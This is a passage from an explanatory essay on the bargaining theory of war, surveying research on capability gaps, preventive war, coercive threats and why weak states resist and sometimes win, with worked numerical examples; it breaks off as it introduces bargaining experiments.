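Suppose the two sides dispute revenue of 1 a year. During the war the government gets 0.6 and the rebels get 0.1, so fighting wastes 0.3. The rebels will make peace for 0.1 a year. Suppose also that the government discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and would need two years on average to defeat a beatable group. It will then fight only while it thinks the chance that the rebels are beatable is above a threshold of 30 per cent. If it begins 90 per cent sure, it will fight for up to six years before it makes a serious offer. If defeating the rebels would take ten years on average, the threshold exceeds 100 per cent and the government settles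 at once.

A strong side is therefore more likely to settle if its opponent is hard to eliminate and can be satisfied with small concessions, if fighting would be very damaging, or if the strong side cares little about the distant future. Rebels who cannot be crushed get terms that last, because accepting them reveals no weakness the government could exploit. Fearon also considers a group that is certain to be crushed as soon as it fights. That group accepts the first offer, so there is no war, but the offer is worth almost nothing when the government can revise its offers quickly.

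Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, find that uncertainty about military strength can prolong a war for years, whereas uncertainty about costs alone should lead to a quick settlement. They observe that in many small rural insurgencies the rebels have essentially no chance of overthrowing the government, but the government may be unable to crush them. Their March 2021 draft gives the Taliban as an example, but the Taliban took Kabul that August as American forces withdrew. An apparently fixed gap can therefore depend heavily on an ally's willingness to stay.

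### Remedies

One remedy is to make the transfer of power more gradual, or to offset it. Fearon mentions the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, so they had less reason to attack. A rising state has good reason to compensate its rivals while they can still hurt it, but little reason once the gap is extreme. Gradual change may still prevent a war at that point, but as with strategic territory, the weaker side can lose everything in small steps.

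Outside enforcement directly addresses the risk that the stronger side will break its promise. Powell compares it to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a court case only if the loser has to accept the ruling. In civil wars, a foreign guarantor can sometimes enforce the agreement. This can work at an extreme gap if the guarantor is strong enough to punish the stronger side and will still be willing to do so years later. A weak people facing the most powerful state in its region may have no such guarantor. The Cherokee had none when the United States broke its treaties with them. If one side is stronger than everyone else combined, nobody can enforce the agreement from outside.

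A lasting means of defence has a better chance of surviving an extreme gap, because the weaker side does not need to be able to win. In the two-period example, suppose the rising side lets the declining side keep a stronghold that no later war could take and that is worth more than half of the second prize. Peace is then worth more than 1.5 to the declining side, so it has no reason to attack. Fearon's unbeatable rebels are in a similar position, since they can hold out but cannot take over the state. Such a defence is difficult to get, because a stronger side that expects to gain from the weaker side's helplessness will not want to provide it, and may attack while the weaker side is building it.

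Reputation is a less reliable restraint. In ordinary repeated dealings, people keep their word because those they cheat can refuse to deal with them again. Fearon compares states with large first-strike advantages to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than duel, but would each most prefer to shoot the other in the back. A side that can eliminate its opponent has little to fear from cheating it, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the opponent could not retaliate. It may still keep its promises if it needs the trust of others who are watching, but that restraint would also weaken if it were far more capable than all of them.

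### Why declining states often do not attack

Preventive wars are perhaps rarer than they should be if growing gaps are so dangerous. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) found that shifts in power had only sometimes led to war. It also found that no democracy had started a preventive war, though leaders of declining authoritarian states had often preferred one. Eisenhower's letter shows that a democratic leader could seriously consider preventive war, but he didn't start one.

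Powell's condition rules out many attacks, since the shift in power has to be large compared with the damage a war would do. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee 2006) examines twelve shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945. Lee argues that war was likely when the declining state planned a war of manoeuvre, and that the shift passed peacefully when it planned a war of attrition. This fits the theory if states expected manoeuvre to bring a quicker and less destructive victory, but twelve cases are too few to separate the effect of military strategy from that of other differences between them.

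States also have options between attacking and doing nothing. Yoder shows in *Hedging for Better Bets* that a declining state can use limited containment to learn more about a rising state's intentions. This helps when the two have compatible goals and the declining state doesn't know it. It would not help in Fearon's basic case, where the declining state already understands the rising state's motives and knows that the shift in power will change the terms of any bargain.

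Leventoğlu and Slantchev, in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the problem that caused it. In the simplest models, war solves it because one side wins everything. But real wars between states usually end in negotiated settlements. If neither side could trust the other before the war, the theory needs to explain why they can afterwards.

The rarity of preventive wars may also be partly due to the threat of them. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, notes that large, rapid shifts in power rarely come from economic growth and mostly come from decisions to arm. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, show that if everyone can see such a decision, the weaker state will not arm, because it knows the stronger one would attack first. If it can arm in secret, it may try, and the stronger state may attack on suspicion alone. Some writers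 now see the same danger in races to build advanced AI. Openness removes the reason to attack on suspicion, but the weaker state then stays unarmed and has to accept whatever terms its weakness allows.

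## Statistics on war between equal and unequal states

In the bargaining models, an extreme gap can be safe or dangerous, depending on who makes the demand and what each side already has. Political scientists have tried to settle this by counting how often equal and unequal pairs of states fought. In most of the older studies, equal pairs fought more often. But critics dispute how these studies measure power, and the data omit many of the weak groups that fared worst.

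### How the studies work

Researchers usually analyze dyad-years, each of which is one pair of states in one year. A world of 190 states has 17,955 pairs, so a study of several decades can cover hundreds of thousands of dyad-years. For each one, researchers record how unequal the two states were and whether a conflict began between them. They then estimate how the chance of conflict changes with the gap, holding constant other factors such as whether the states share a border.

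Most of the data come from the Correlates of War project, an archive that the political scientist J. David Singer founded in the 1960s. The project generally requires about 1,000 battle deaths before it calls a conflict a war. Wars are rare, so many studies count militarized interstate disputes instead. As *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025) explains, these are incidents in which one government deliberately and openly threatens, displays or uses force against another. Counts of disputes therefore include cases in which a strong state gets its way with a threat, which counts of wars omit.

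The record of disputes has errors. Gibler, Miller and Little spent five years checking it against historical sources. In *An Analysis of the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) Dataset, 1816-2001*, they recommended dropping 251 cases, over a tenth of the total, because they could find no militarized incident or because the same dispute was already in the data.

Most studies measure strength with the project's Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a state's shares of the world's military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A state with 2 per cent of the world's military personnel, 4 per cent of military spending, 6 per cent each of iron and steel production and energy consumption, and 3 per cent each of total and urban population would score 4 per cent. If its neighbour scores 0.4 per cent, the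 gap is ten to one.

The index does not include training, technology, leadership or nuclear weapons. It would not have measured the intelligence service and army reforms that helped Japan beat Russia in 1904–05. It also gives a lot of weight to population and heavy industry. In 2007, China scored about 0.20 and the United States about 0.14, though American forces were far more advanced.

### Studies that find equality more dangerous

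Erich Weede's 1976 article, *Overwhelming Preponderance as a Pacifying Condition Among Contiguous Asian Dyads, 1950–1969*, examines how superiority affects the risk of war between neighbouring Asian states. Weede thought these states had more irreconcilable disputes than neighbours elsewhere and fewer multilateral arrangements to contain them. He argued that only an overwhelming superiority, of about ten to one, substantially reduces the risk of war. The data mostly supported this, but the result was statistically significant only in combination with other variables.

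A threshold like this fits the simplified bargaining case, in which the risk of war falls only once the strong side demands everything. If that is what happened in Asia, the most unequal states stayed at peace because the weak ones gave in, not because the strong ones left them alone.

Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) covers all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. When Bremer considered each condition separately, rough equality was associated with more war, as were six other conditions. When he considered them together, neither state being overwhelmingly stronger was still associated with more war, but it ranked fifth in importance, after being close neighbours, having no alliance, lacking an advanced economy and lacking democracy.

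Other studies focus on great powers. Kim (1992), in *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo*, examined the years from 1648 to 1815. The standard index doesn't go back that far, so he built his own from army size, population and sea power, and added the support each side could expect from states with similar alliances. He found that war was most likely when a challenger, with its allies, had caught up with the dominant power. This is the central claim of power transition theory, which Organski founded.

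In Kim's most unequal pair, the weaker side had about 15 per cent of the stronger side's capability. He calculates that going from that gap to equality raises the probability of war from about 62 to 96 per cent. This calculation leaves out the variables other than power, so 62 per cent is not an estimate of how often very unequal great powers fought. The change in the odds is more informative because it does not depend on the starting level. Going from the widest gap to equality multiplies the odds of war by about 14, which would raise a 5 per cent chance of war to about 43 per cent.

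The sample is small, and its cases are not independent. Kim has only ten pairs for 1800 to 1815, when several states were reacting to the same French expansion. He treats his significance tests as a rough guide. He left out Austria, Prussia, Sweden and the Ottoman Empire because he had no suitable sea-power figures for them, even though Austria and Prussia fought each other repeatedly in the eighteenth century.

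Moul (2003), in *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989*, reaches a similar conclusion for a later period, that approximate parity encouraged war among great powers already in a dispute. He calls the evidence "very strong" but criticizes most earlier tests for looking at pairs of states in isolation, ignoring alliances and geography, and mixing ordinary balances of power with nuclear "balances of terror". Two nuclear powers may be roughly equal and still avoid war because each could destroy the other, so their peace is weak evidence about the effect of parity without nuclear weapons.

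Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, suggests why equality might be dangerous. In his bargaining game, a challenger makes a single offer without knowing the least the defender will accept. His formal and statistical analysis indicates that this uncertainty is greatest near parity and makes militarized conflict more likely there.

Hidden strengths are less likely to change the winner when the gap between two sides is wide. Suppose each side's real strength can differ from its visible strength by up to 20 per cent. If both have a visible strength of 100, either could be the stronger, by as much as 120 to 80. If one has 100 and the other 10, the first has at least 80 and the second at most 12, so the first is still more than six times as strong. This example only covers uncertainty about strength, not about how much suffering the weaker side will accept to keep its independence.

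### Size, distance and shared history

Large states fight more often than small ones, which complicates any study of capability gaps. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, compares conflict to gravity. Larger countries have more ability and reason to fight, and distance reduces the risk. He argues that size and distance are more strongly related to conflict than any other factor identified in studies of war, yet most of these studies do not properly account for size.

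Hegre finds that unequal pairs of states look more peaceful, but that an increase in one state's power still raises the risk of conflict. A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose the odds of conflict rise by half whenever either state doubles in power, and fall by a fifth whenever the ratio between the two states doubles. If the stronger state doubles its power, both effects apply, and the odds rise by 20 per cent (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). If the weaker state loses half its power instead, the ratio also doubles, but the odds fall by about 47 per cent (0.8 / 1.5 ≈ 0.53).

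A capability gap can widen because the stronger state gains power or because the weaker state loses it, and a comparison that looks only at ratios would treat these changes as the same. Based on Hegre's results, we should not expect a gap to bring peace when it widens because the stronger state has become stronger, even if unequal pairs of states have fought less on average.

Distance also changes the effective gap between two states. The economist Kenneth Boulding used the term "loss-of-strength gradient" for the decline in a state's usable power as it fights farther from home. Suppose A has ten times B's capability but loses half its remaining usable strength every 2,000 kilometres. If B is 6,000 kilometres away, A arrives with 10/8, or 1.25 times, B's strength. The two would be close to parity on B's territory, even though the index would put A's advantage at ten to one.

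*Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that researchers who leave out this gradient misjudge how relative power affects conflict. The omission could distort results in either direction. If a strong state fights a distant weak one, researchers may record a war between unequal states even though the forces that met were fairly even. If the two never fight, they may attribute the peace to the power gap when distance was the cause. The problem is smaller for neighbours, so tests like Weede's avoid much of it.

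Neighbours often became states at about the same time and in similar circumstances, as the Spanish American republics did in the early nineteenth century and many African countries did around 1960. Such states might start out roughly equal and also have unsettled borders, so equality would accompany quarrels without necessarily causing them. To separate the effect of equality from that of unsettled borders, a study would have to compare equal and unequal neighbours with similar histories and border disputes.

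Most pairs of states, such as Bolivia and Bhutan, have hardly any occasion to fight. Beck, King and Zeng, in *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, complain that results in this field often change from one article to the next. They conjecture that the causes of conflict have tiny effects on the vast majority of pairs and large, stable effects on the few where conflict was already likely. If they are right, an average over all pairs is a poor guide to how a wide capability gap affects two hostile neighbours.

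### Better measures, and power compared with possessions

The capability index should help predict who wins a dispute if it measures power well, but Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* that the capability ratio does barely better than random guessing. They used machine learning on the same data to build the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which predicts outcomes about ten times better than the ratio. The score estimates the chance that each side would win a dispute or that neither would.

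The usual ratio therefore loses much of the information in its components. It may still contain some information about power, despite its poor record in disputes. If hopelessly weak states usually give in before a dispute begins, the weak states that do end up in disputes will tend to have an advantage the index doesn't measure, such as mountains, an ally or unusual determination. The ratio would then look useless among disputes even if it were good at predicting who gives in beforehand. The new score has a related weakness, because researchers fit it to disputes that happened and then apply it to pairs of states that never had one.

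The choice of measure changes at least one important result. Carroll and Kenkel repeated a 2008 study by William Reed and colleagues that compared the distribution of power with the distribution of benefits. With the new score, conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had most of the power, which contradicts the original conclusions but matches Powell's model. In 18 other studies that had included power only as a background variable, the new score usually improved the fit as well.

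Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, test a similar idea with simpler measures. In the basic version of their model, political institutions fix what each side gets in peacetime, and only war can change it quickly. A side that is stronger militarily than politically therefore has a reason to attack. Their data cover 325 pairs of neighbouring states from 1960 to 2011. For each pair, they subtract one state's share of the combined GDP from its share of the combined troops, and call the size of the difference the mismatch. If one state has 70 per cent of the troops and half of the GDP, the mismatch is 0.2.

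Going from no mismatch to the largest possible one, a difference of 1, multiplies the odds of a new conflict by 8.9, or by 8.0 to 12.0 depending on which other variables are included. Real differences are usually much smaller. In the simplest estimate by Herrera and colleagues, a mismatch of 0.2 raises the yearly chance of a new conflict from about 5 to about 7 per cent. They often call these conflicts wars, but they are militarized disputes, many of which may have been no more than threats.

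As in Powell's model, two states with a 95-to-5 gap in troops need not go to war if the gap in their GDP is the same. But GDP is a crude measure of what a state gets in peacetime, and preparing for war could cause a mismatch between troops and GDP, rather than the mismatch causing war. North Korea has a much larger army than South Korea and a far smaller economy, largely because it has prepared for war with the South for decades. Herrera and colleagues describe their results as correlations and leave the question of cause to later work.

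The same pattern appears inside countries. Morelli, Ogliari and Hong, in *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict*, compared ethnic groups with their governments. A summary by the journal Economic Policy, *Mismatches in ethnic groups' political and military power*, reports that civil conflict is more likely when there is a large mismatch between a group's military and political power. This evidence is useful because it covers groups with no state of their own, which most of the other studies cannot.

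### The missing cases

These studies include a pair only if the Correlates of War project recognises both sides as states. Before 1920, recognition generally required a population of at least 500,000 and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. The Cherokee and the Zulu kingdom did not qualify. The project lists colonial wars separately, and most studies of pairs leave them out, partly because the index has no score for the weaker side. This excludes a large share of the most unequal wars of the past two centuries, which would otherwise count against the idea that a wide gap keeps the peace.

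Civil wars provide some of this missing evidence. Butler and Gates (2009), in *Asymmetry, Parity, and (Civil) War*, examine whether theories about power between states also apply to governments and rebels, where one side may have almost no capabilities. Rebels often start out far weaker than the government, and in each of those wars a large capability gap failed to prevent fighting. But a study of rebellions alone leaves out the groups that were too weak or too frightened to start one.

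Counts of wars also miss cases in which a weak state submits without fighting. In autumn 1939, Finland refused Soviet demands and fought the Winter War, while Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave in and accepted Soviet military bases. Finland lost about a tenth of its territory but kept its independence. In 1940 the Soviet Union occupied and annexed the Baltic states almost without fighting. A count of wars includes the war with Finland but records peace with the three states that lost their independence. A count of disputes could include the Soviet ultimatums of June 1940, but it would still miss any concession that a weak state made before anyone openly threatened it.

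The Baltic states disappear from the data after their annexation and return only in 1991, so the data omit the half-century in which they had no independence. Such omissions can make wide gaps look safer than they were. In a hypothetical case, ten weak states each start a century next to a strong one. After ten years, the strong neighbours annex five of them without a fight and a sixth after a war, while the other four survive. The data then contain one war in 460 dyad-years, or about 0.2 per cent a year. If ten equal pairs fight four wars over a century and all survive, the data contain four wars in 1,000 dyad-years, or 0.4 per cent a year. Unequal pairs would look about half as prone to war, even though six of the ten weak states no longer exist.

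These omissions affect the studies of great powers least. A great power always counted as a state, and others could seldom annex it without a war that historians would notice. The finding that near-equality made war between great powers more likely is therefore fairly secure, especially since Kim and Moul both found it in different centuries. But even the widest gap in Kim's data was only about seven to one. The evidence on gaps of ten to one or more depends much more on weak states, and these data are worst at recording when such states surrendered quietly or disappeared. We can reasonably conclude from this evidence that recognised states have seldom fought wars across such gaps, but not that the weaker states were safe.

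## Why weak states refuse threats and sometimes win wars

A state that threatens another usually picks a weaker one, and more often than not the weaker state refuses at least part of the demand. In the simplest bargaining model this shouldn't happen, because a state that expects to lose a war does better to settle. The stronger side also loses a fair number of the wars that follow, which makes those wars harder to explain.

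### Threats since 1918

Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, searched conflict datasets and histories and found 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. He counted only demands for a material change, which excluded China's 1950 warning to the United States not to cross into North Korea, since American forces had not yet crossed. He also excluded threats to rebels, threats between states already at war and unstated demands. He didn't count cases where a state seized an island and then told the owner to drop its claim, since the owner could comply by doing nothing. He included threats that look like bluffs or pretexts in hindsight, because the target may not have recognized them as such at the time.

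A count of militarized disputes is a poor substitute for Sechser's list of threats, because only 124 of the 1,881 disputes recorded for the same years match a threat on the list. He also suspects that records of disputes and crises miss some of the most successful threats, which worked so quickly that there was no military action to record.

The state making the threat scored higher on the standard capability index in 68 per cent of the pairs and had the larger military budget in 78 per cent. These figures show which side was stronger but not by how much. The target complied in full in 87 of the 210 cases (41 per cent), and stronger challengers succeeded less often than weaker ones.

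| State making the threat | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Spent less than the target | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |

These simple comparisons don't prove that strength makes a threat less effective. A state that spends less than its target has good reason to threaten only when it expects to succeed. A stronger state may also demand more. On Duck of Minerva, Arena objects that we can learn little about coercive power from success rates unless we know the size of the demands. Suppose a strong state demands 80 per cent of a province and succeeds four times in ten, while a weaker one demands 30 per cent and succeeds six times in ten. The strong state succeeds less often but gains more on average, 32 per cent of the province per threat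 compared with 18 per cent.

A state that refuses a threat can still lose what it was told to give up. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out the next year. Sechser counts the threat as a failure and records the later use of force separately.

### The fear of further demands

Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that weak states often refuse demands to protect their reputations. A state that gives in shows that it yields to threats, so it may soon face another demand. The stronger side could compensate by asking for less or offering something in return. But Sechser thinks strong states are more likely to underestimate how much a target worries about its reputation, and so offer too little.

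Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models how the possibility of a second dispute affects the first. The challenger makes a demand, and the target accepts it or fights. The challenger doesn't know whether the target is soft or "tough". A tough target would suffer relatively little from a war.

Suppose the challenger would win a war with probability 0.7, and a war would do damage worth 0.1 of the prize to a tough target and 0.2 to a soft one. If there is only one dispute, a tough target will accept any demand up to 0.8 and a soft one any demand up to 0.9. Now suppose there is an even chance of a second dispute over an equal prize. If a soft target accepts a high demand in the first dispute, the challenger learns that it is soft and will demand 0.9 in the second. If it fights, the challenger will think it is tough and demand only 0.8. Fighting therefore saves the soft target 0.1 if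 there is a second dispute, or 0.05 on average, so it will refuse any demand above 0.85 in the first.

The challenger can demand 0.8, which either kind of target will accept, or demand 0.85 and fight if the target is tough. If a war would cost it 0.05, the higher demand is better as long as the chance of facing a tough target is below 40 per cent. A weaker challenger would be more careful. If it had an even chance of winning, and a war would cost it 0.1 and the two kinds of target 0.05 and 0.1, it would take the risk only if the chance of facing a tough target was below 25 per cent. If the challenger's initial estimate of that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the overall risk that its first threat will fail is about 3 per cent for the weaker challenger and 8 per cent for the stronger one.

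In this model, strong states take more risks because they lose less in a war and gain more from learning which targets are likely to give in. Threats are also more likely to succeed against targets with a reputation for toughness, because challengers demand less from them.

This effect reverses at the most extreme gaps, where even a tough target would rather hand over the whole prize than fight. The same reversal occurs in the simpler case where the strong side makes the only demand.

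In *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, Sechser (2018) tested the argument about reputation on more than 200 threats. As the argument predicts, challengers succeeded more often when they had limited ability to make further demands. Such challengers might also ask for less to begin with, which would help them succeed for a different reason.

Sechser's main historical example is the crisis that led to the Winter War. Stalin demanded islands, a naval base at Hanko, and a new border on the Karelian isthmus to protect Leningrad from a German attack. His negotiators tried to find Finland's limit by pointing at a map and asking about one island after another, but the Finns recognized the tactic and refused to cooperate. Stalin moderated some of his demands but conceded little, because he was confident that Finland would not dare to fight. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers,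 and Finland ceded more than Stalin had originally demanded.

### Demands that threaten survival

Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* puts more weight on what the stronger side is demanding now. It examines 30 crises between the United States and much weaker states from 1950 to 2011. American leaders chose coercion, meaning threats or limited force, in 23 of them and went straight to full-scale force in the other seven. The weaker state resisted in about half of the coercion cases, and about half of those disputes were settled only by war. Threats alone failed in 13 of the 19 crises in which the United States tried them. The United States still achieved its main aims in 20 of the 30 crises, sometimes by going to war.

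Haun argues that a state that expects an easy victory has little reason to settle for less, so it makes heavy demands, such as the surrender of home territory or a change of government. Threats are unlikely to persuade rulers to accept the end of their state or their own rule while they can still resist. Saddam Hussein rejected such a demand in March 2003, when President George W. Bush gave him 48 hours to leave Iraq.

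A smaller concession can also be dangerous for a ruler with enemies at home. In February 1991, after weeks of bombing, Saddam accepted a Soviet plan that gave him three weeks to withdraw from Kuwait. President George H. W. Bush insisted on 48 hours, which would have forced the Iraqi army to abandon its heavy weapons. Saddam chose to face a ground war instead. Shia and Kurdish revolts broke out after his defeat, so he had reason to fear looking weak.

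Sometimes the stronger side wants its threat to fail. In January 1991, American leaders worried that Saddam would comply at the last moment, because his best troops would then survive and he could threaten his neighbours again. Haun also thinks George W. Bush had already decided on war when he took his case against Iraq to the United Nations, and was counting on Iraq to refuse so that he could justify the war. A weak state that refuses in these circumstances may not be making a mistake, since complying might not save it.

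Haun (2010) disagrees with Sechser about how much the fear of further demands matters. In *On Death Ground*, he studied 116 very unequal crises from 1918 to 2003 and found that coercion succeeded in just over half. He concludes that great powers have mostly made their promises believable by forming coalitions, bringing other great powers into the negotiations or trading concessions step by step. But Sechser's explanation could still hold for the crises in which coercion failed, because the targets that gave in may have been the ones that received believable promises.

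The two explanations are also hard to separate. Giving Stalin the land he asked for would have endangered Finland's survival mainly because he might come back for the rest. Haun mentions Czechoslovakia and the three Baltic states as rare cases of weak states that gave up home territory under threat, and all four lost their independence within a year of their first concessions.

### Threats that cost too little

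Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's 2016 book *Cheap Threats* gives another reason why American threats fail. As Sechser explains in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, she argues that a threat is convincing when it is expensive or risky to make, because a state that cared little about the dispute wouldn't bother. Sechser's own data partly fit this idea. Half of the threats that came with troop mobilizations or other military displays succeeded, compared with one in eight of the rest.

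Since the last years of the Cold War, the United States has made using force less of a burden on itself by relying on volunteers, contractors, drones, allies and borrowed money. Chamberlain argues that its opponents therefore learn little about its determination from its threats. In her case studies, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi expected the Americans to "drop a few bombs and go home".

She calculates that 55 per cent of American threats succeeded during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards, but there were only 11 cases in the first period and eight in the second. Sechser disputes three of her six Cold War successes. One is a nuclear threat to China in 1953, which may never have reached Chinese officials. Another is the bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong in December 1972, after which North Vietnam signed terms almost identical to ones it had accepted three months earlier. The third is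 Syria's retreat from Jordan in 1970, which Sechser attributes to mechanical breakdowns and fierce Jordanian resistance. Haun counts the retreat as a success for coercion but gives much of the credit to the Jordanian defence and the threat of Israeli air power.

If Sechser is right about all three cases, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 per cent and the decline almost disappears. This is also a problem for the broader claim in *Contra Schelling* that changes in world politics have made coercion by a dominant power less effective, because American threats may never have worked very well.

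Sechser also doubts the logic of Chamberlain's argument. If using force were really such a small burden for the United States, its opponents should expect it to keep using force until they gave in. He thinks they resist because the burden is still too large. Air strikes require little of the United States, but a long ground war still requires a lot, and opponents can see that it wants to avoid one. In 2011, for example, President Obama said publicly that he would not send ground troops to Libya. Gaddafi resisted, and that October, after months of NATO air strikes, Libyan rebels killed him. He may have judged American intentions correctly but underestimated the danger from his enemies at home.

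### Comparing the explanations

In *From Melos to Baghdad*, Allen and Fordham (2011) used records of disputes and crises to test whether weak states refuse threats because they doubt them, because a guerrilla war would make conquest unattractive, because they care deeply about sovereignty and territory, or because their political institutions make it hard to concede. According to PoliSciData's summary of the article, *Why Weak States Refuse Powerful Demands*, weak states resisted more often when the threat was less credible, and when the dispute involved their sovereignty or territory, even if they were likely to lose a war.

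This supports Haun's emphasis on what the stronger side demands. It only partly supports Chamberlain, since a threat can lack credibility for reasons other than how little it requires of the state making it. One weakness is that few of the recorded disputes involve the kind of explicit demand that Sechser looked for.

Allen, Bell and Clay (2018) find in *Deadly Triangles* that a regional rivalry can make a weak state either more or less likely to resist a major power. Their examples, from the years after the September 2001 attacks, are Pakistan as a state less likely to resist and Iraq as one more likely to.

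Weak states may therefore refuse because they expect the stronger side to give up early, or because they expect it never to be satisfied. A wider gap in military power should reduce the first worry for the side making the threat, but it makes the second one worse, because the target has less means of holding it to a promise. (Researchers have also studied this trade-off in a survey experiment.)

### Why the weaker side sometimes wins

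The stronger side usually wins if a refusal leads to war. But Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) found that the weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of very unequal wars since 1800. The weaker side's share of victories rose from about 12 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century to just over half after 1950. His list includes colonial wars and rebellions, which most studies of pairs of states leave out.

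Arreguín-Toft measures a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halves the stronger side's figure, because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere, and includes the war if the ratio is still at least five to one. Before halving, the ratio is at least ten to one. A country with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent meets this threshold, since 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10, so some of these wars may have been much less unequal than a tenfold gap suggests. The weakest groups may also have surrendered without a war, so a weak side chosen at random would probably have had less than a 30 per cent chance of winning.

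Andrew Mack had tried to explain such victories in a 1975 article, *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*. He argued that only the weaker side fights for its survival. If the war drags on, the stronger side's voters, or rival elites if it is a dictatorship, tire of it and make their government stop, even if its army is undefeated. On this view, a wider gap can hurt the stronger side, because it has less at stake and finds the losses harder to justify. Mack applied the argument to the American defeat in Vietnam.

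Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states often behave as if their survival were at stake. Britain fought two small republics in southern Africa from 1899 to 1902 because it believed that the sea route to India, and so its empire, depended on the result. Mack's argument also doesn't explain why some unequal wars end quickly, before anyone tires of them. And if the gap in power alone determined how much each side cared, weak sides should have won about equally often in every period. This last objection is weaker than it looks, because the same gap in power could go with a wider gap in determination in 1960 than in 1860 if, for example, nationalism had made people more willing to die for self-rule.

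Arreguín-Toft argues that the result depends on how the two sides' strategies match. The stronger side can attack the enemy's armed forces directly, or use what he calls barbarism, which includes deliberate attacks on civilians. The weaker side can defend itself directly with its army, or avoid battle and fight as guerrillas. When both sides fight directly, the stronger one can use its full advantage and the war tends to be short. Barbarism can also work against guerrillas, because they depend on the population for food and shelter. The stronger side won about three-quarters of the wars in which the strategies matched in one of these ways.

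When a conventional army chases guerrillas, it has trouble finding anything to destroy, and the war may last long enough for the political pressure that Mack described to build. The weaker side won more than 60 per cent of the wars with mismatched approaches. Arreguín-Toft thinks such mismatches have become more common, which would help explain why weak sides now win more often.

But the conditions that shape each side's choice of strategy also affect who wins. Guerrillas need somewhere to hide, people who will feed them and often a friendly country across the border. A weak side without these may fight in the open because it has no alternative, and it would probably lose whatever strategy it used. His comparison therefore doesn't show that any weak side could improve its chances this much by switching to guerrilla war. He also records only one strategy per side for each war, though both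 sides may change strategy several times in a long war.

### Afghanistan from 2001 to 2021

The Taliban fought the United States in two ways. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States demanded that the Taliban hand over Osama bin Laden and close al-Qaeda's camps. They refused, and American bombing began on 7 October. The Taliban tried to hold their front lines and cities against Afghan opponents who had American air support. They lost Kabul within six weeks and Kandahar, their last stronghold, in early December.

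The Taliban returned as guerrillas, with refuges in Pakistan. The United States had about 100,000 troops in Afghanistan at the peak, and the Taliban could not have beaten them in open battle. The United States achieved one of its aims when its forces killed bin Laden in 2011, but it also wanted an Afghan government that could survive without American support. It agreed in February 2020 to withdraw, and the Taliban entered Kabul in August 2021 after much of the Afghan army had surrendered or gone home.

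Arreguín-Toft's explanation fits the Taliban's record well, since they lost in about two months when they fought directly but outlasted the Americans once they avoided direct battle. Mack's argument helps explain why the United States left while its army was undefeated, since the country's survival did not depend on who ruled Kabul. It doesn't explain why leaving took 20 years. American strategy also didn't always fit Arreguín-Toft's categories. From 2009, commanders tried to protect civilians and win their support, which is neither a direct attack on an army nor barbarism.

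Neither explanation helps much in understanding the defeat of the Afghan government, which on paper had far more soldiers than the Taliban. *Deficiency of Disparity*, which uses this war as an example, puts more weight on readiness, foreign intervention and the ability to project power than on abstract measures of strength. The Afghan army relied on American air support and maintenance, and many of its soldiers were unwilling to fight for the government once these were gone.

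The Taliban's refusal in 2001 is harder to explain. Its leaders may have feared that handing over a Muslim guest would split their movement, which would fit Haun's argument about survival. They may also have expected little more than a repeat of the 1998 American missile strikes, which would fit Chamberlain's argument. Both motives could have contributed.

### Destroying, governing and persuading

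The United States defeated the Taliban's army in about two months but could not establish a lasting government in 20 years. Destroying an army requires no cooperation from its soldiers, and a larger gap in weapons makes it easier.

To govern a population, the stronger side needs many people to pay taxes, obey officials and report rebels, even when no soldier is watching. A larger gap helps only if it is in something that governing requires, such as money, local knowledge or police per inhabitant, so better bombers add little. This is one reason why, as Haun points out, the occupations of Iraq and Afghanistan could cost more than the invasions. If the stronger side could watch and police everyone cheaply, the weaker side would lose much of the protection it gets from being hard to govern.

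Coercion by threat requires the weaker side's consent, even if unwilling. According to *Coercion Theory* (2020), American military professionals tend to dislike the idea that coercion depends on the enemy's cooperation, because they want to keep the initiative. A larger capability gap may not make consent easier to get. It makes the weaker side's defeat more certain, but it also tempts the stronger side to demand more and makes the stronger side's promises harder to trust.

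A weaker people can gain something by refusing to cooperate with a state that has to govern or persuade them. Refusal gives them little leverage if the stronger side only wants their land, as settlers and armies did in some colonial wars. They then have to make the attack too damaging to the attacker or find someone else to stop it.

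## Experiments on power, promises and fighting

States choose whom to threaten and what to demand, so it is hard to isolate the effect of a power difference in historical records. In an experiment, the researcher decides who is stronger and keeps everything else the same. This makes cause and effect easier to identify, but the participants have no real armies or territory, so they bargain over money or imagine a crisis.

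### Bargaining for money while power shifts

In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2017) tested private information and the commitment problem, the two explanations for war that Fearon found convincing. Participants bargained for money while power shifted between them.

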